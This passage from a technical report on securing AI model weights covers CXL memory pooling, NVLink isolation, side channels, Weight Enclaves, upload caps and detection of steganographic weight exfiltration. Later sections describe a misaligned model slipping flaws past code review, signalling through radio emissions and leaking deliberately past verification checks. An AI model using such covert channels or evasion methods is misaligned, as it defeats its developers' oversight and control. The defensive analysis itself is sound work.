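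1. The program gets an ID from the new hardware instead of from the operating system, and requests access to a range of the pool.
2. If the fabric manager approves, it adds the program to the permission table. It also issues a label, which is an authentication code computed from the host's identity, the program's ID, the location of its page table and the approved memory range.
3. Whenever the operating system switches to the program, the program asks the hardware to authenticate it. The hardware reads the current ID and page-table location from the processor's registers and checks them using the label.
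4. If the check succeeds, the processor adds the ID to unused bits of every memory address the program sends out.
5. The checking unit, which sits between the processor's last cache and the memory, looks up each request in the permission table. It sends loads to the pool at once but withholds the data until it has confirmed permission. It holds stores back until then.

In the example, the attacker on A could still map the weights into a hostile program, but the checking unit would block that program's requests because they would lack an approved ID. On B, the attacker could write to the weights only if the table gave a program there write permission.

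With 256 hosts, 128 programs on each and 4 KB pages, a simple table of every program's permissions for every page would take up 2 TiB for a 1 TiB pool. Space-Control instead uses one 64-byte entry for each range of memory, regardless of the range's length. Even if every 4 KB page had its own entry, the table would take up only 1.56% of the pool. A model's weights could occupy one continuous range and need only one entry.

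The researchers tested the design in two hardware simulators, gem5 and SST, with up to eight hosts sharing 16 GiB of memory. They measured how many more processor cycles each instruction took than on an ordinary CXL system.

| Permission table | Cache for permissions | Extra cycles per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, one host | None | 7.3% on average |
| One entry, eight hosts | None | 12.1% on average |
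| One entry per 4 KB page | None | 5.7% to about 280%, depending on the program |
| One entry per 4 KB page | 16 KB | 3.3% |

The test programs were graph algorithms, such as PageRank and triangle counting, and the slowdown was greatest for those that access memory irregularly. A server loading a model reads the weights in long continuous stretches, so its overhead should be near the bottom of these ranges. The simulations did not include an AI model or a GPU.

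Space-Control checks loads and stores from the main processor but leaves out the GPU, which is a serious gap. Goswami and colleagues assume that GPUs and other devices can't reach the shared region without special mappings, but CAIRN gives GPUs direct access so they can fetch the weights. To protect a system like CAIRN, Space-Control would have to authenticate the GPU's transfers too.

The design removes the operating system from the trusted computing base, but the fabric manager, the CXL hardware, the new units and the serving program remain in it. Every host needs the new units, since an ordinary processor attached to the same region would send its requests unchecked. Side channels and physical attacks are out of scope.

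The authentication step also needs more work. The label contains no fingerprint of the program's code, so it doesn't prove that the approved program is the genuine serving software. The hardware computes its own label to compare with the fabric manager's, but the published formulas use different keys and inputs, so the two labels would not normally be equal. A real chip would need a more precise rule for matching them.

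### One-way memory with COSM

Sundaravarathan and colleagues, at Arizona State University and Intel, place the check in the pool's memory controller instead. Their design, COSM, gives each host separate read and write permissions for each region. Suppose a loader host installs the weights that A and B will use. The permissions could be

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

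where the columns represent the loader, A and B, the top row gives write permission and the bottom row gives read permission. The loader can write the weights but not read them back, while A and B can only read them. The operator can withdraw the loader's write permission after it finishes.

These permissions make the region a data diode, a connection that carries data in only one direction. Organisations use data diodes to move information between networks with different security levels. The researchers describe COSM's isolation as close to an air gap. COSM can also inspect data in the pool before another host reads it, for example to check that a file has the expected format.

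Because the device enforces the permissions, a compromised operating system on B could not overwrite the weights. But any program on A could still read them, since the prototype checks only which host sent a request. Space-Control would prevent that, so the two designs would work well together.

The researchers built COSM on a programmable chip connected to two Intel servers, with 32 GB of shared memory. The chip has a table of up to 32 rules for each server's link and applies them in order. When the rules blocked all of the second server's requests, the first server had as much bandwidth as when the second was idle.

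Permitted traffic from the second server reduced the first server's bandwidth. This could let a host with read-only access get around the diode. It would send a message by alternating between heavy and light reading, and the writing host would receive it by timing its own requests. The researchers did not test for this channel, but an operator who needs a true air gap should assume that it exists.

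### When two addresses lead to the same memory

Permission checks are of little use if the pool's decoders send two different addresses to the same memory. Boje showed that a CXL device can do this without the host detecting it. Boje used a programmable chip set up as a 16 GiB memory device and changed its address logic so that the highest address bit was always 0. The upper 8 GiB of addresses then led to the same memory as the lower 8 GiB.

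A test program wrote a pattern to the lower half and read the upper half, then did the reverse. At first it found thousands of mismatches because the processor's caches still held old data. After Boje changed the program to write whole cache lines and flush the caches, the two halves matched exactly in repeated runs. The device still appeared to the host as a normal 16 GiB memory.

Linux crashed when it used more than about 8 GiB of this device as ordinary memory, because it stored different data in the same cells. Boje avoided this by accessing the device directly through a device file, as CAIRN and the Seagate system do with their pools.

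In a pool that serves several hosts, the same fault could give two tenants overlapping memory. One tenant could then read or alter the other's weights using only addresses it had permission to use. Boje discusses this case but tests only one host, with an attacker who controls both the device and the host's operating system. A real attacker would probably need to tamper with the device's firmware or supply chain. This risk is greater than with ordinary memory modules because CXL devices have much more complex logic and often have updatable firmware.

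Space-Control and COSM don't address this problem, because both rely on the pool hardware working correctly. Before putting a device into service, an operator could write a different pattern from each host and check for overlaps. That would catch a permanent fault like Boje's, but not an address overlap that begins later.

### Moving a region to another host

Pooling saves memory because the manager can take a region from one host and give it to another. If nobody erases the region first, the new host may be able to read the previous host's weights.

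An operating system normally fills memory with zeros before giving it to a program. But Goswami and colleagues note that systems map shared CXL memory as a device file to avoid this, because zeroing would destroy the data that other hosts need to read. Whoever manages the pool therefore has to erase a region before reassigning it.

The steps Fan and colleagues describe for releasing a region do not include erasing it. Their software uses the pool for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model does not have to process the same text again. The first program to open a blank region formats it, and later programs use whatever contents they find. If the manager gave an unerased region to another tenant running the same software, that tenant's program could use the old cache as if it were its own.

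If the system fails five times to free a region, it stops trying and leaves the memory allocated until an operator intervenes. This is a sensible way to keep the service running, but weights in that region could remain readable long after their owner thought they were gone.

Erasing a 140 GB model would take 35 seconds at 4 GB/s, the speed at which CAIRN writes to its pool. If the device encrypted each region with a separate key, it could instead delete the key and make the old contents unreadable immediately.

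The previous host's access also has to end. If its mapping stays active in the device, it can read the new tenant's weights or overwrite them. Its processor may also have changes in its cache that it hasn't yet written to the pool, and these could land on top of the new data. A safe transfer would follow this order:

1. Stop the programs and DMA transfers that use the region.
2. Flush the old host's caches.
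3. Remove the old host's access at the device.
4. Erase the region.
5. Give the new host access.

Removing access at the device matters because a compromised operating system on the old host could keep its own mapping. In Space-Control, access can similarly persist after the fabric manager withdraws a permission. The manager sends each host a message to discard any cached copy, but requests already in progress can still complete. Goswami and colleagues say this leaves a brief window, lasting at most two such messages, in which an attacker could violate isolation. The manager should wait for that window to pass before erasing the region.

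### Pooled weights today

Keeping weights in a shared CXL pool is still experimental. Commercial switches that let several hosts share a pool are available, according to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*. But CAIRN's developers did not have such a switch, so they emulated a 96 GB pool with two virtual machines on a single server. Fan and colleagues used a prototype with only two ports. *CCCL* (2026) describes two other systems, Beluga and TraCT, that use shared CXL memory for KV caches. None of these projects reports a production service with its weights in a shared pool.

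An owner who wants to use a pool today can store the weights there only in encrypted form. Each host's confidential VM would get the decryption key after attestation, copy the weights into its private memory, check their authentication codes and decrypt them. The VMs could share one encrypted copy because the key would belong to the model rather than to a particular VM. An attacker who exploited a compromised switch, overlapping addresses or leftover data would get only ciphertext.

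The disadvantage is that the GPU could no longer copy usable weights directly from the pool. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential mode, sending a 140 GB model from the VM to the GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds to load it from CAIRN's unprotected pool. The extra delay is acceptable for a model that stays in HBM after loading, but a service that fetched expert layers from the pool during inference would be slowed by every fetch.

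## What happens when accelerators can reach one another's memory?

When accelerators can reach one another's memory, an attacker who controls one may be able to read or change weights on the others. The exposed memory is the HBM that holds the running model, while a CXL pool creates a similar risk in a separate memory device. Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how administrators have set up the rack.

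### What the GPUs send one another

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. A common solution is to give each GPU part of every large matrix. With two GPUs, a multiplication becomes

$$xW = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$$

The first GPU stores one part of the weight matrix $W$, called $W_1$, and the second stores the rest, $W_2$. Each multiplies its weights by the matching part of the input $x$, and the GPUs then add their results. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it takes up 134 MB in a 16-bit format, but the result for one token takes up only 16 KB. During inference, the GPUs therefore exchange intermediate results and leave the weights in place.

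Weights do cross the links in large training runs, and when a fast loader copies them from another GPU at start-up.

An inference service can reduce its exposure by giving other GPUs access only to the buffers for intermediate results. CUDA's handles for individual allocations allow this, but an older CUDA call opens all of a GPU's ordinary allocations to another GPU in the same program.

### Mapping memory on another machine

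NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack from the previous generation, has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Nine switch trays connect them over NVLink. The trays run separate operating systems, so a program on one tray needs help to map GPU memory on another. NVIDIA describes the sequence:

1. The first program allocates GPU memory and creates a handle for it. This gives the memory a fabric address, which other GPUs on the NVLink network can use.
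2. The program sends the handle to a second program on another tray.
3. The second program asks its GPU driver to import the memory.
4. IMEX, a privileged service on the compute trays, gets the mapping details from the first tray over the ordinary network.
5. The second tray's driver maps some of its program's virtual addresses to the fabric address.
6. When the second program reads one of those addresses, its GPU finds that the memory belongs to another GPU and sends the request over NVLink.

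An attacker who controlled the importing tray's driver might be able to skip IMEX and write a fabric address directly into the page table. Memory appears to get a fabric address only when a program exports it, so not exporting the weights should make this attack harder.

IMEX separates users with channels, which appear as files on each tray. Users can share memory only through a channel they can both open. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* describes a misconfiguration in which an administrator assigns channel 1 to one user and channel 2 to another, but leaves channel 0 open to everyone. The driver always picks the lowest-numbered channel a user can open, so both users end up on channel 0 with no isolation between them.

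The administrator also has to assign channels consistently across trays and recreate them after every reboot. NVIDIA recommends automating this and describes a job-scheduler plugin that does so. But channels rely on file permissions, which anyone with root access to a tray can override. Channels are therefore better suited to colleagues sharing a cluster than to competing companies with administrator rights on their own trays.

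### Dividing a rack between tenants

Partitions provide stronger separation. A partition is a group of GPUs that can reach one another's memory over NVLink, and NVIDIA says there is no communication path between GPUs in different partitions. Each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and partitions do not share NVLink connections.

By default, all 72 GPUs in the rack are in one partition (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split them into two. The operator logs in to the lead switch, deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds 36 GPUs to each. The GPUs still report their old partition until they are reset, so the operator should finish resetting them before letting in a new tenant.

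Partitions can identify GPUs by location or by a number that NVIDIA assigns during manufacture. With location-based partitions, a replacement tray automatically joins the partition assigned to that slot. This makes repairs easier, but a tray put in the wrong slot could join another tenant's partition. Identifying GPUs by number avoids that mistake, but the operator then has to add each replacement explicitly.

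Tenants may also have some control over how their GPUs are partitioned. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes management software that lets tenants assign their GPUs to logical partitions without knowing how the rack is wired, but the operator still sets up the underlying controller.

| Check | Who sets it | What a mistake could expose |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink partition | Rack operator, through the switch controller | Tenants' GPUs can send requests to one another |
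| IMEX channel | Administrator of each tray | Users can import one another's exported memory |
| Handle | Program that exports the memory | A recipient on the same channel can map that memory |
| GPU page table | Driver on the importing tray | A false entry may lead to another GPU's memory |

If the operator leaves two tenants in the same partition, only the other three checks separate them. An attacker who got past those could copy 140 GB of weights in about 0.16 seconds, because each GPU in NVIDIA's guide has 18 links running at 50 GB/s apiece.

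NVIDIA says job schedulers and IMEX often provide enough isolation without partitions. That may be true inside one company, but an owner of valuable weights should insist on a separate partition if other companies use the same rack. Partitions don't isolate storage or other networks, so those need their own controls.

### When the processor and GPU share memory

On a server that connects its GPUs by PCIe, the processor and GPU have separate memories, and the link between them is a natural place to put a firewall. NVIDIA's newer racks instead use a coherent link, which lets each chip access the other's memory with ordinary loads and stores while the hardware keeps their caches consistent. NVIDIA says programs on its Vera Rubin rack can treat the processor's DRAM and the GPU's HBM as a single pool.

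A shared address space makes it easier to run models that don't fit in HBM, but it removes the separation that PCIe provided. Access then depends on the page tables and other checks on both chips. If those checks rely on the operating system, an attacker with root privileges can copy the weights, as Naskar's attack did from shared DRAM on a Jetson board.

The GB200 has a feature called Extended GPU Memory, which reserves part of the processor's DRAM for GPUs. The two GPUs connected to each processor can both access this memory, and their requests bypass the translation stage that normally keeps virtual machines apart. If the operator gives the two GPUs to different tenants, either tenant could reach weights that the other has stored there. Correct NVLink partitions wouldn't prevent this, because the requests don't travel over NVLink.

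NVIDIA advises operators to enable the feature only if a single partition contains the whole tray. The guide's commands for enabling and disabling it are identical, and both set it to false, so an operator should check the status the GPU reports afterwards.

### Network cards that read GPU memory

NVIDIA's *Enhancing Application Portability and Compatibility across New Platforms* explains that GPUs in the same rack communicate over NVLink, while GPUs in different racks use RDMA. With RDMA, the network cards access HBM directly, as they do in Perplexity's system for updating weights.

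The program must first register a region of memory with its network card. The card records the region's location and permissions and issues a 32-bit remote key. When a request arrives, the card checks that:

- the key matches a registered region
- the requested addresses are inside that region
- the region allows the requested operation
- the connection and the region belong to the same protection domain, a group that the program has set up.

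If a program registers a whole 140 GB model for remote reading, any machine with the key and a suitable connection can copy it. Registering only the communication buffers limits what other machines can reach, as it does with NVLink. Ordinary RDMA traffic contains the key in plaintext, so the key gives little protection against someone who can watch the network. That person might also be able to forge requests on an existing connection, so traffic that leaves a trusted area needs encryption.

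Confidential computing makes direct transfers harder because the GPU must exclude untrusted devices while still accepting data from other machines. Asad and Grunseid describe transfers between servers as structurally harder in confidential mode but did not measure the overhead.

### What NVLink traffic reveals

NVLink traffic can reveal what another GPU is doing, even when permissions are correct. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a local server with eight P100 GPUs and on V100 GPUs in Google's cloud.

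The attacks used two kinds of leak. The first was timing: a spy program repeatedly copied 256 bytes between two GPUs and measured how long each copy took. Another program's transfer of just 4 bytes over the same link could slow the copy by more than 10%. The second leak came from NVIDIA's performance counters, some of which included traffic from every program on the link.

| Test on Google's cloud | Leak used | Result |
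|---|---|---|
| Identify one of 18 programs on two GPUs, same VM | Timing | F1 score of 96.8% |
| Identify one of 18 programs on eight GPUs, same VM | Timing | F1 score of 73.4% |
| Identify one of 18 programs on eight GPUs, same VM | Timing and counters | F1 score of 85.4% |
| Identify one of 50 animated characters, different VMs | Counters | F1 score of 88.6% |
| Send a hidden message between GPUs, same VM | Timing | 70.59 kbit/s, with 4.78% errors |

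Ten of the 18 programs were neural networks that the victim was training, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The attack identified which of these known networks was running but did not recover any weights or the details of individual layers.

The test across VMs used the graphics program Blender, not an AI model. The victim rendered characters on two GPUs, while the spy had two other GPUs in a separate VM. The NVLink connection between the two pairs was unused, but the spy's counters still changed in a pattern that depended on the victim's traffic. NVIDIA has offered a way to restrict these counters since 2019, but a cloud customer could get around it by installing an older driver in their own VM.

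The hidden-message test needed a cooperating program on the sending side. If an attacker had such a program with access to the weights, sending 1 TB would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{70{,}590\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 1.13 \times 10^8\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 3.6 years, even without correcting the errors. Our 140 GB model would take about six months, but a 256-bit key would take less than 4 milliseconds. NVBleed is therefore much more useful for stealing keys or learning what a competitor is running than for copying a large model.

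Zhang and colleagues did not test GPUs connected through NVLink switches, so the results may not apply to a modern rack. Partitions give each tenant separate links, but the tenants' traffic still passes through the same switch trays, so contention inside a switch might leak similar information.

Blocking the counters would have stopped the attack across VMs but not the timing attacks. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's confidential mode disables GPU profiling and CUDA's event timers, partly to prevent timing leaks. But Zhang and colleagues timed their copies with the host processor's clock, which programs can still use.

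### Encrypting the links

On Hopper, NVIDIA supports assigning eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches to one confidential VM, which keeps other tenants off the fabric. Blackwell adds NVLink encryption for confidential computing on up to eight GPUs. Someone who taps a link between them should get only ciphertext, although the timing and amount of traffic may still be visible.

The SL5 draft requires link encryption for accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights. Thiergart and colleagues would apply the rule to every chip-to-chip connection, including NVLink, the competing UALink standard and custom designs. The draft also has rules for keeping the host out, because link encryption alone doesn't protect data when it leaves the group of accelerators.

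The encryption usually slows well-configured inference by a few per cent. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode also blocks NVLink multicast, in which a switch delivers one message to several GPUs, so programs that use it need a different method. Confidential mode also delayed each GPU program launch by about 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU group, compared with 12 on a single GPU.

### One boundary around 72 GPUs

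The GB200 rack cannot offer the same protection, because its Grace processors do not support confidential computing. NVIDIA added that support to the Vera processor and describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The environment covers 72 GPUs and 36 processors. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data on every bus, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance close to that of an unencrypted system. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

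The independent evidence comes from smaller systems. Gu and colleagues studied the security of one H100, and Asad and Grunseid studied the speed of eight B200s. Their results make NVIDIA's performance claim plausible for some workloads, but they aren't evidence that the rack's isolation works.

When a model needs many GPUs, a rack-wide boundary protects it from the host and from probes on the links, but everything inside the boundary has to be trustworthy. The rack has about 20.7 TB of HBM and up to 54 TB of processor memory. If one confidential VM controls all of it, an attacker who breaks into that VM could reach every model in that memory. Before releasing a key, the owner would also have to verify all the GPUs and processors, and any switches that could affect the protection.

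A break-in exposes less when the boundaries are smaller. A group of four Rubin GPUs has 1.15 TB of HBM, and an attacker who took over one group would not automatically reach models in the other 17 groups. But a model too large for one group would have to send data across a boundary, with separate attestation and encryption on each side. An owner should therefore choose the smallest group that can run the model well.

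## What if the program allowed to read the weights is the leak?

Memory access controls cannot stop a program from leaking weights that it has permission to read. An inference program needs that permission for the whole model, and if an attacker takes over the program, the hardware will keep allowing its reads. The owner then has to rely on controls over which code runs next to the weights and how much data can leave.

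Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by letting the program compute on encrypted weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not yet practical at the scale and speed inference requires.

Nevo lists several ways an attacker can subvert approved code. They can exploit a flaw in the machine-learning software, slip code into a component that developers install, or write a prompt that makes the serving program execute commands. Attestation may not reveal any of this, because the fingerprint still matches if the attacker breaks in after the code has loaded or if the owner approved the infected component.

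### Safe operations that leak in combination

Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are harmless individually. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations. One multiplies an input by a weight matrix, and the other encrypts a result and sends it out. An inference service needs both. But if the input is all zeros except for a single 1, the multiplication simply copies out one row of the matrix:

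$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A compromised host that could choose the input and then call the export operation would get one row of weights each time. Extracting a matrix with 8,192 rows would take 8,192 rounds, and the accelerator would never run unsigned code or make a forbidden read.

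The SL5 draft requires organisations to prevent such combinations, and notes that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism for doing so.

### Signatures, sequences and fused kernels

The simplest control is the draft's rule that only signed code may run near the most sensitive weights. Researchers also cannot use interactive coding tools there. Requiring signatures keeps out an attacker's own copying program, but it would allow both operations in the matrix example because both would have valid signatures.

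According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels also call for an audit to ensure that the code uses the weights only as the workload requires. Such an audit is feasible for a short program but much harder for a serving program built on CUDA, because outside auditors cannot read CUDA's closed-source parts.

The draft suggests two ways to deal with combinations. One is to check the whole sequence of operations, as Ascend-CC does before it decrypts the weights. This would block the matrix example, because no approved sequence would export the result of the first multiplication. Checking sequences suits a service that repeats the same steps for every request. But commercial servers constantly regroup requests, and the steps can change with the length of the text, so the owner would have to approve many sequences or a rule for generating them. The method suits interpretability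 research, which studies how a model works internally, even less, because researchers need to extract intermediate results and keep changing which ones.

The other suggestion is to use fused kernels, GPU programs that each combine many operations. If one kernel ran the multiplication and all the later layers, the host would receive only the final result and could not export the intermediate ones. The owner could do this without waiting for chipmakers to add features, but would have to write and check more complicated software. A model spread over several GPUs must also pass intermediate results between them, so reviewers would still need to check how the kernels work together. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both approaches as an open question for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

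Even a perfectly checked kernel has to produce output that depends on the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that researchers in 2024 recovered the exact final layer of a model using only its public interface. Reviewers can therefore hope to show that a kernel leaks slowly, but not that it leaks nothing.

### Weight Enclaves and the outbound cap

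Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the number of systems with access to the weights by putting those systems in Weight Enclaves. These are small isolated networks inside a lab's larger secure network, which has no outside connection. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability take place inside an enclave. Everything else stays outside and sends requests to the model. Enclaves contain as little software as possible and have no direct network links to one another.

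An attacker who controls a program in the enclave still has to get the weights across the enclave's boundary. The draft places a hardware limit there on the rate of outgoing data, which works even if nobody notices the theft. Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its accompanying report describes its weight protections as aimed at non-state attackers.

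The draft leaves the level of the cap open. For a model with 1 TB of weights, a cap of 1 megabit per second would give

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^6\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^6\ \text{seconds} \approx 93\ \text{days}$$

At 100 Mbit/s, the same theft would take 22 hours. Both figures are for a thief who sends every bit of the weights through one boundary. The table shows how the time changes if the thief compresses the weights first or takes a share from each of several enclaves.

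| What the thief sends | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of 16-bit weights | 93 days | 22 hours |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per weight | 6.7 days | 1.6 hours |
| The same model at 0.1 bits per weight | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Uncompressed weights, a tenth from each of ten enclaves | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |

A lab with ten enclaves holding the same model should therefore set its cap for all ten together.

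Distributed training conflicts with the cap more directly. Gradients take up as much space as the weights, so a link fast enough to exchange them after every step could also be used to steal the model. The draft therefore requires physical media for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under the rule.

### Compressing the weights

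The 4-bit row reflects how much companies already compress models to run them cheaply. A thief can compress the model further, because they can repair the stolen copy afterwards with more training, at a small fraction of the original cost.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Retraining | MMLU score |
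|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 1 billion tokens | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 1 billion tokens | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 50 million tokens | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 50 million tokens | 48.5 |

The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost much more, but it also received a twentieth of the retraining, so the results don't establish how well large models tolerate this compression.

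The 0.1-bit figure is far more speculative. It comes from Llama-3-70B, for which Brown and colleagues measured how close the compressed numbers stayed to the originals but did not test whether the model could still answer questions. An owner setting a cap should assume that thieves can reach 4 bits and allow for something near 1, but there is little evidence for the 8-minute theft in the table.

Compression matters even more when a longer theft is more likely to end in discovery. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who smuggles out a model with 1.8 trillion weights in text sent to 200,000 accounts, using a tenth of the data in each response. On their figures, this would take 6,000 days uncompressed or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the attacker's chances of finishing are

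$$0.999^{6000} \approx 0.25\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.999^{188} \approx 83\%$$

The daily chance of detection is an assumption, so neither percentage is a forecast, but the gap between them would be wide for many plausible values of that chance. If each user also received one image a day, stealing the weights with compression would take about four days, because images contain so much more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping image and voice systems physically separate from the servers that hold the language model.

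The researchers also tried to make the weights harder to compress, but extra training increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. Hiding a watermark in each server's copy takes fewer resources. The watermark records where and when that copy was in use. It survived further training, though the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. It would help an owner trace a theft but would not prevent one.

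### How much output has to leave

The cap cannot be lower than the traffic that users need. Thiergart and colleagues therefore state that the weights must be substantially larger than the outputs that cross the boundary, or the organisation needs other controls.

A large public service probably fails this condition. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap that allowed this traffic through one boundary, at 93 Mbit/s, would therefore also let the whole model out in a day. Greenblatt had expected a better ratio of model size to output for a lab's most capable model, but called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the datacentre in person, and a 60% chance that they would be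 a useful line of defence.

The main example in the SL5 draft is an easier case, in which a lab uses its best model internally to automate AI research and gives the public no access. At 2 bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s carries 62,500 tokens per second, enough for 625 AI agents each writing 100 tokens per second. The lab can also keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave and send out only final results. The draft also suggests exporting a high-level experiment plan and having a less capable model outside carry it out.

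A cap offers little protection for smaller secrets. The text-compression post gives the example of a team that uses a private LoRA adapter of 10 to 200 MB with a public model and generates 0.7 GB of output a day. At that rate, a thief would need between 20 minutes and about seven hours to send out the adapter. Thiergart points out in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that a valuable research idea may amount to a few lines of code.

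Compressing legitimate output allows a lower cap. In the scheme that Redwood Research proposed, a weaker model that the lab can afford to lose runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each token the strong model will write. Only a correction has to cross. If the weaker model gave a token probability $p$, the correction costs about

$$-\log_2 p\ \text{bits}$$

so a token it thought 90% likely costs 0.15 bits. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested methods of this kind in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The last column below applies their results to a service with 1 TB of output a day and a 1 TB model.

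| Method | Output size after compression | Time to steal the model at the new cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 day |
| Prediction by a general model, on chatbot conversations | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Prediction by a model adapted to the topic | About 10% | 10 days |
| Asking the model to shorten its answer first, on maths and coding | About 3% | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers from the strong model | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days to 4.6 years |

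In the last method, a weaker model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten questions and revises its draft. This corrected 23–72% of the weaker model's mistakes on easier tests but only 7–38% on harder ones, so a lab could not yet run a service this way. The method that predicts each token reproduces the text exactly and is much closer to practical use. These gains also depend on the thief having no comparable way to shrink the weights. Compressing the model 14-fold roughly cancels out the benefit of compressing the output 10-fold.

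### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who filled the outbound link with weights would leave users without answers, and someone would notice. A patient attacker would instead hide data in normal responses by influencing which of several plausible words the model uses.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this on a separate trusted server. The inference server picks each token using random numbers generated from a recorded seed. The trusted server repeats the calculation with the same seed for a secret random sample of responses and compares the tokens. Small rounding differences between GPUs cause some honest mismatches, and an attacker can hide stolen data only among those. For a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's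 capacity, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days.

Individual mismatches proved difficult to turn into a useful alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. Within 250 responses, this rule flagged nearly every honest stream of traffic and missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed. The paper's replacement rule builds up evidence over many responses. It caught all of those attacks, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

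An attacker who knows the seed can do better. On one of the four models, the new check never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses. At that rate, a service producing 1 TB of text a day would take about 18 months to leak a 1 TB model, or a little over five weeks if the attacker compressed the model 14-fold first. These estimates assume that every response carries stolen data and that the check would keep missing the leak over a much longer period, which the tests do not show. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, so keys should never be in memory that the serving program can read.

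### Insiders and the model itself

An employee with permission to use the weights can misuse that permission, just as malware can. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of whom must have the highest clearance. It suggests splitting cryptographic keys between them so that neither person can act alone. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner could keep the weights sealed from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out foreign agents without government help.

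The model itself is another kind of insider, and it can act through both tool calls and the code it writes. If a lab uses AI to write and review the software that runs in an enclave, a misaligned model could try to get a flaw past review and into signed code. The draft also raises the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying a chip's radio emissions, which is one reason the draft's design includes shielded racks.

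Repeating the calculation on a trusted server would not catch a model that leaks deliberately. The trusted server runs the same model, so it would produce the same text and find no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. A bandwidth cap still works, because it limits outgoing data regardless of who or what sends it.

But the cap protects only against bulk theft. A 1 Mbit/s link has ample room for a harmful instruction or a sabotaged experiment plan, and the enclave is supposed to let plans out. Redwood Research adds that an attacker who controls the datacentre could leave the weights where they are and use the model there. A misaligned model with control of its own servers could do the same. The draft's lack of measures specific to misaligned models matters most here, since its defences against theft by states do little about a model that misbehaves without leaving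 its servers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that containment could gain time but that no system could hold a superintelligent model indefinitely.

### The cost to research

The main practical objection to Weight Enclaves is that they would slow research. Engineers are used to changing a line of code and running it immediately, but inside an enclave each change would need testing and a signature first. In the talk, Thiergart made a similar point about government secrecy, saying that AI companies would lose a prohibitive amount of productivity under the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret programmes.

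The draft proposes applying the strictest rules only where code accesses the most sensitive weights. In the larger secure network, researchers can try out code that humans have not fully reviewed. AI models can run experiments there too, in confined environments with limited privileges, and less sensitive models can stay there permanently.

This is a good answer for research that only needs to send the model requests. It is less convincing for interpretability and for work on new training methods, which need direct access to the weights and frequent changes to the code. Those fields include much of the research meant to make models safer, so a lab that adopted enclaves without a fast process for testing and signing new code could slow its safety work more than its other research.

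*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, recommends starting early on preparation that barely affects developers, such as laying extra network cables or recording which websites staff depend on. The productivity loss comes from the final switch to an isolated network. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype datacentre with AI labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Before committing their main research to the system, the labs could use the prototype to measure how long a signed code change takes.
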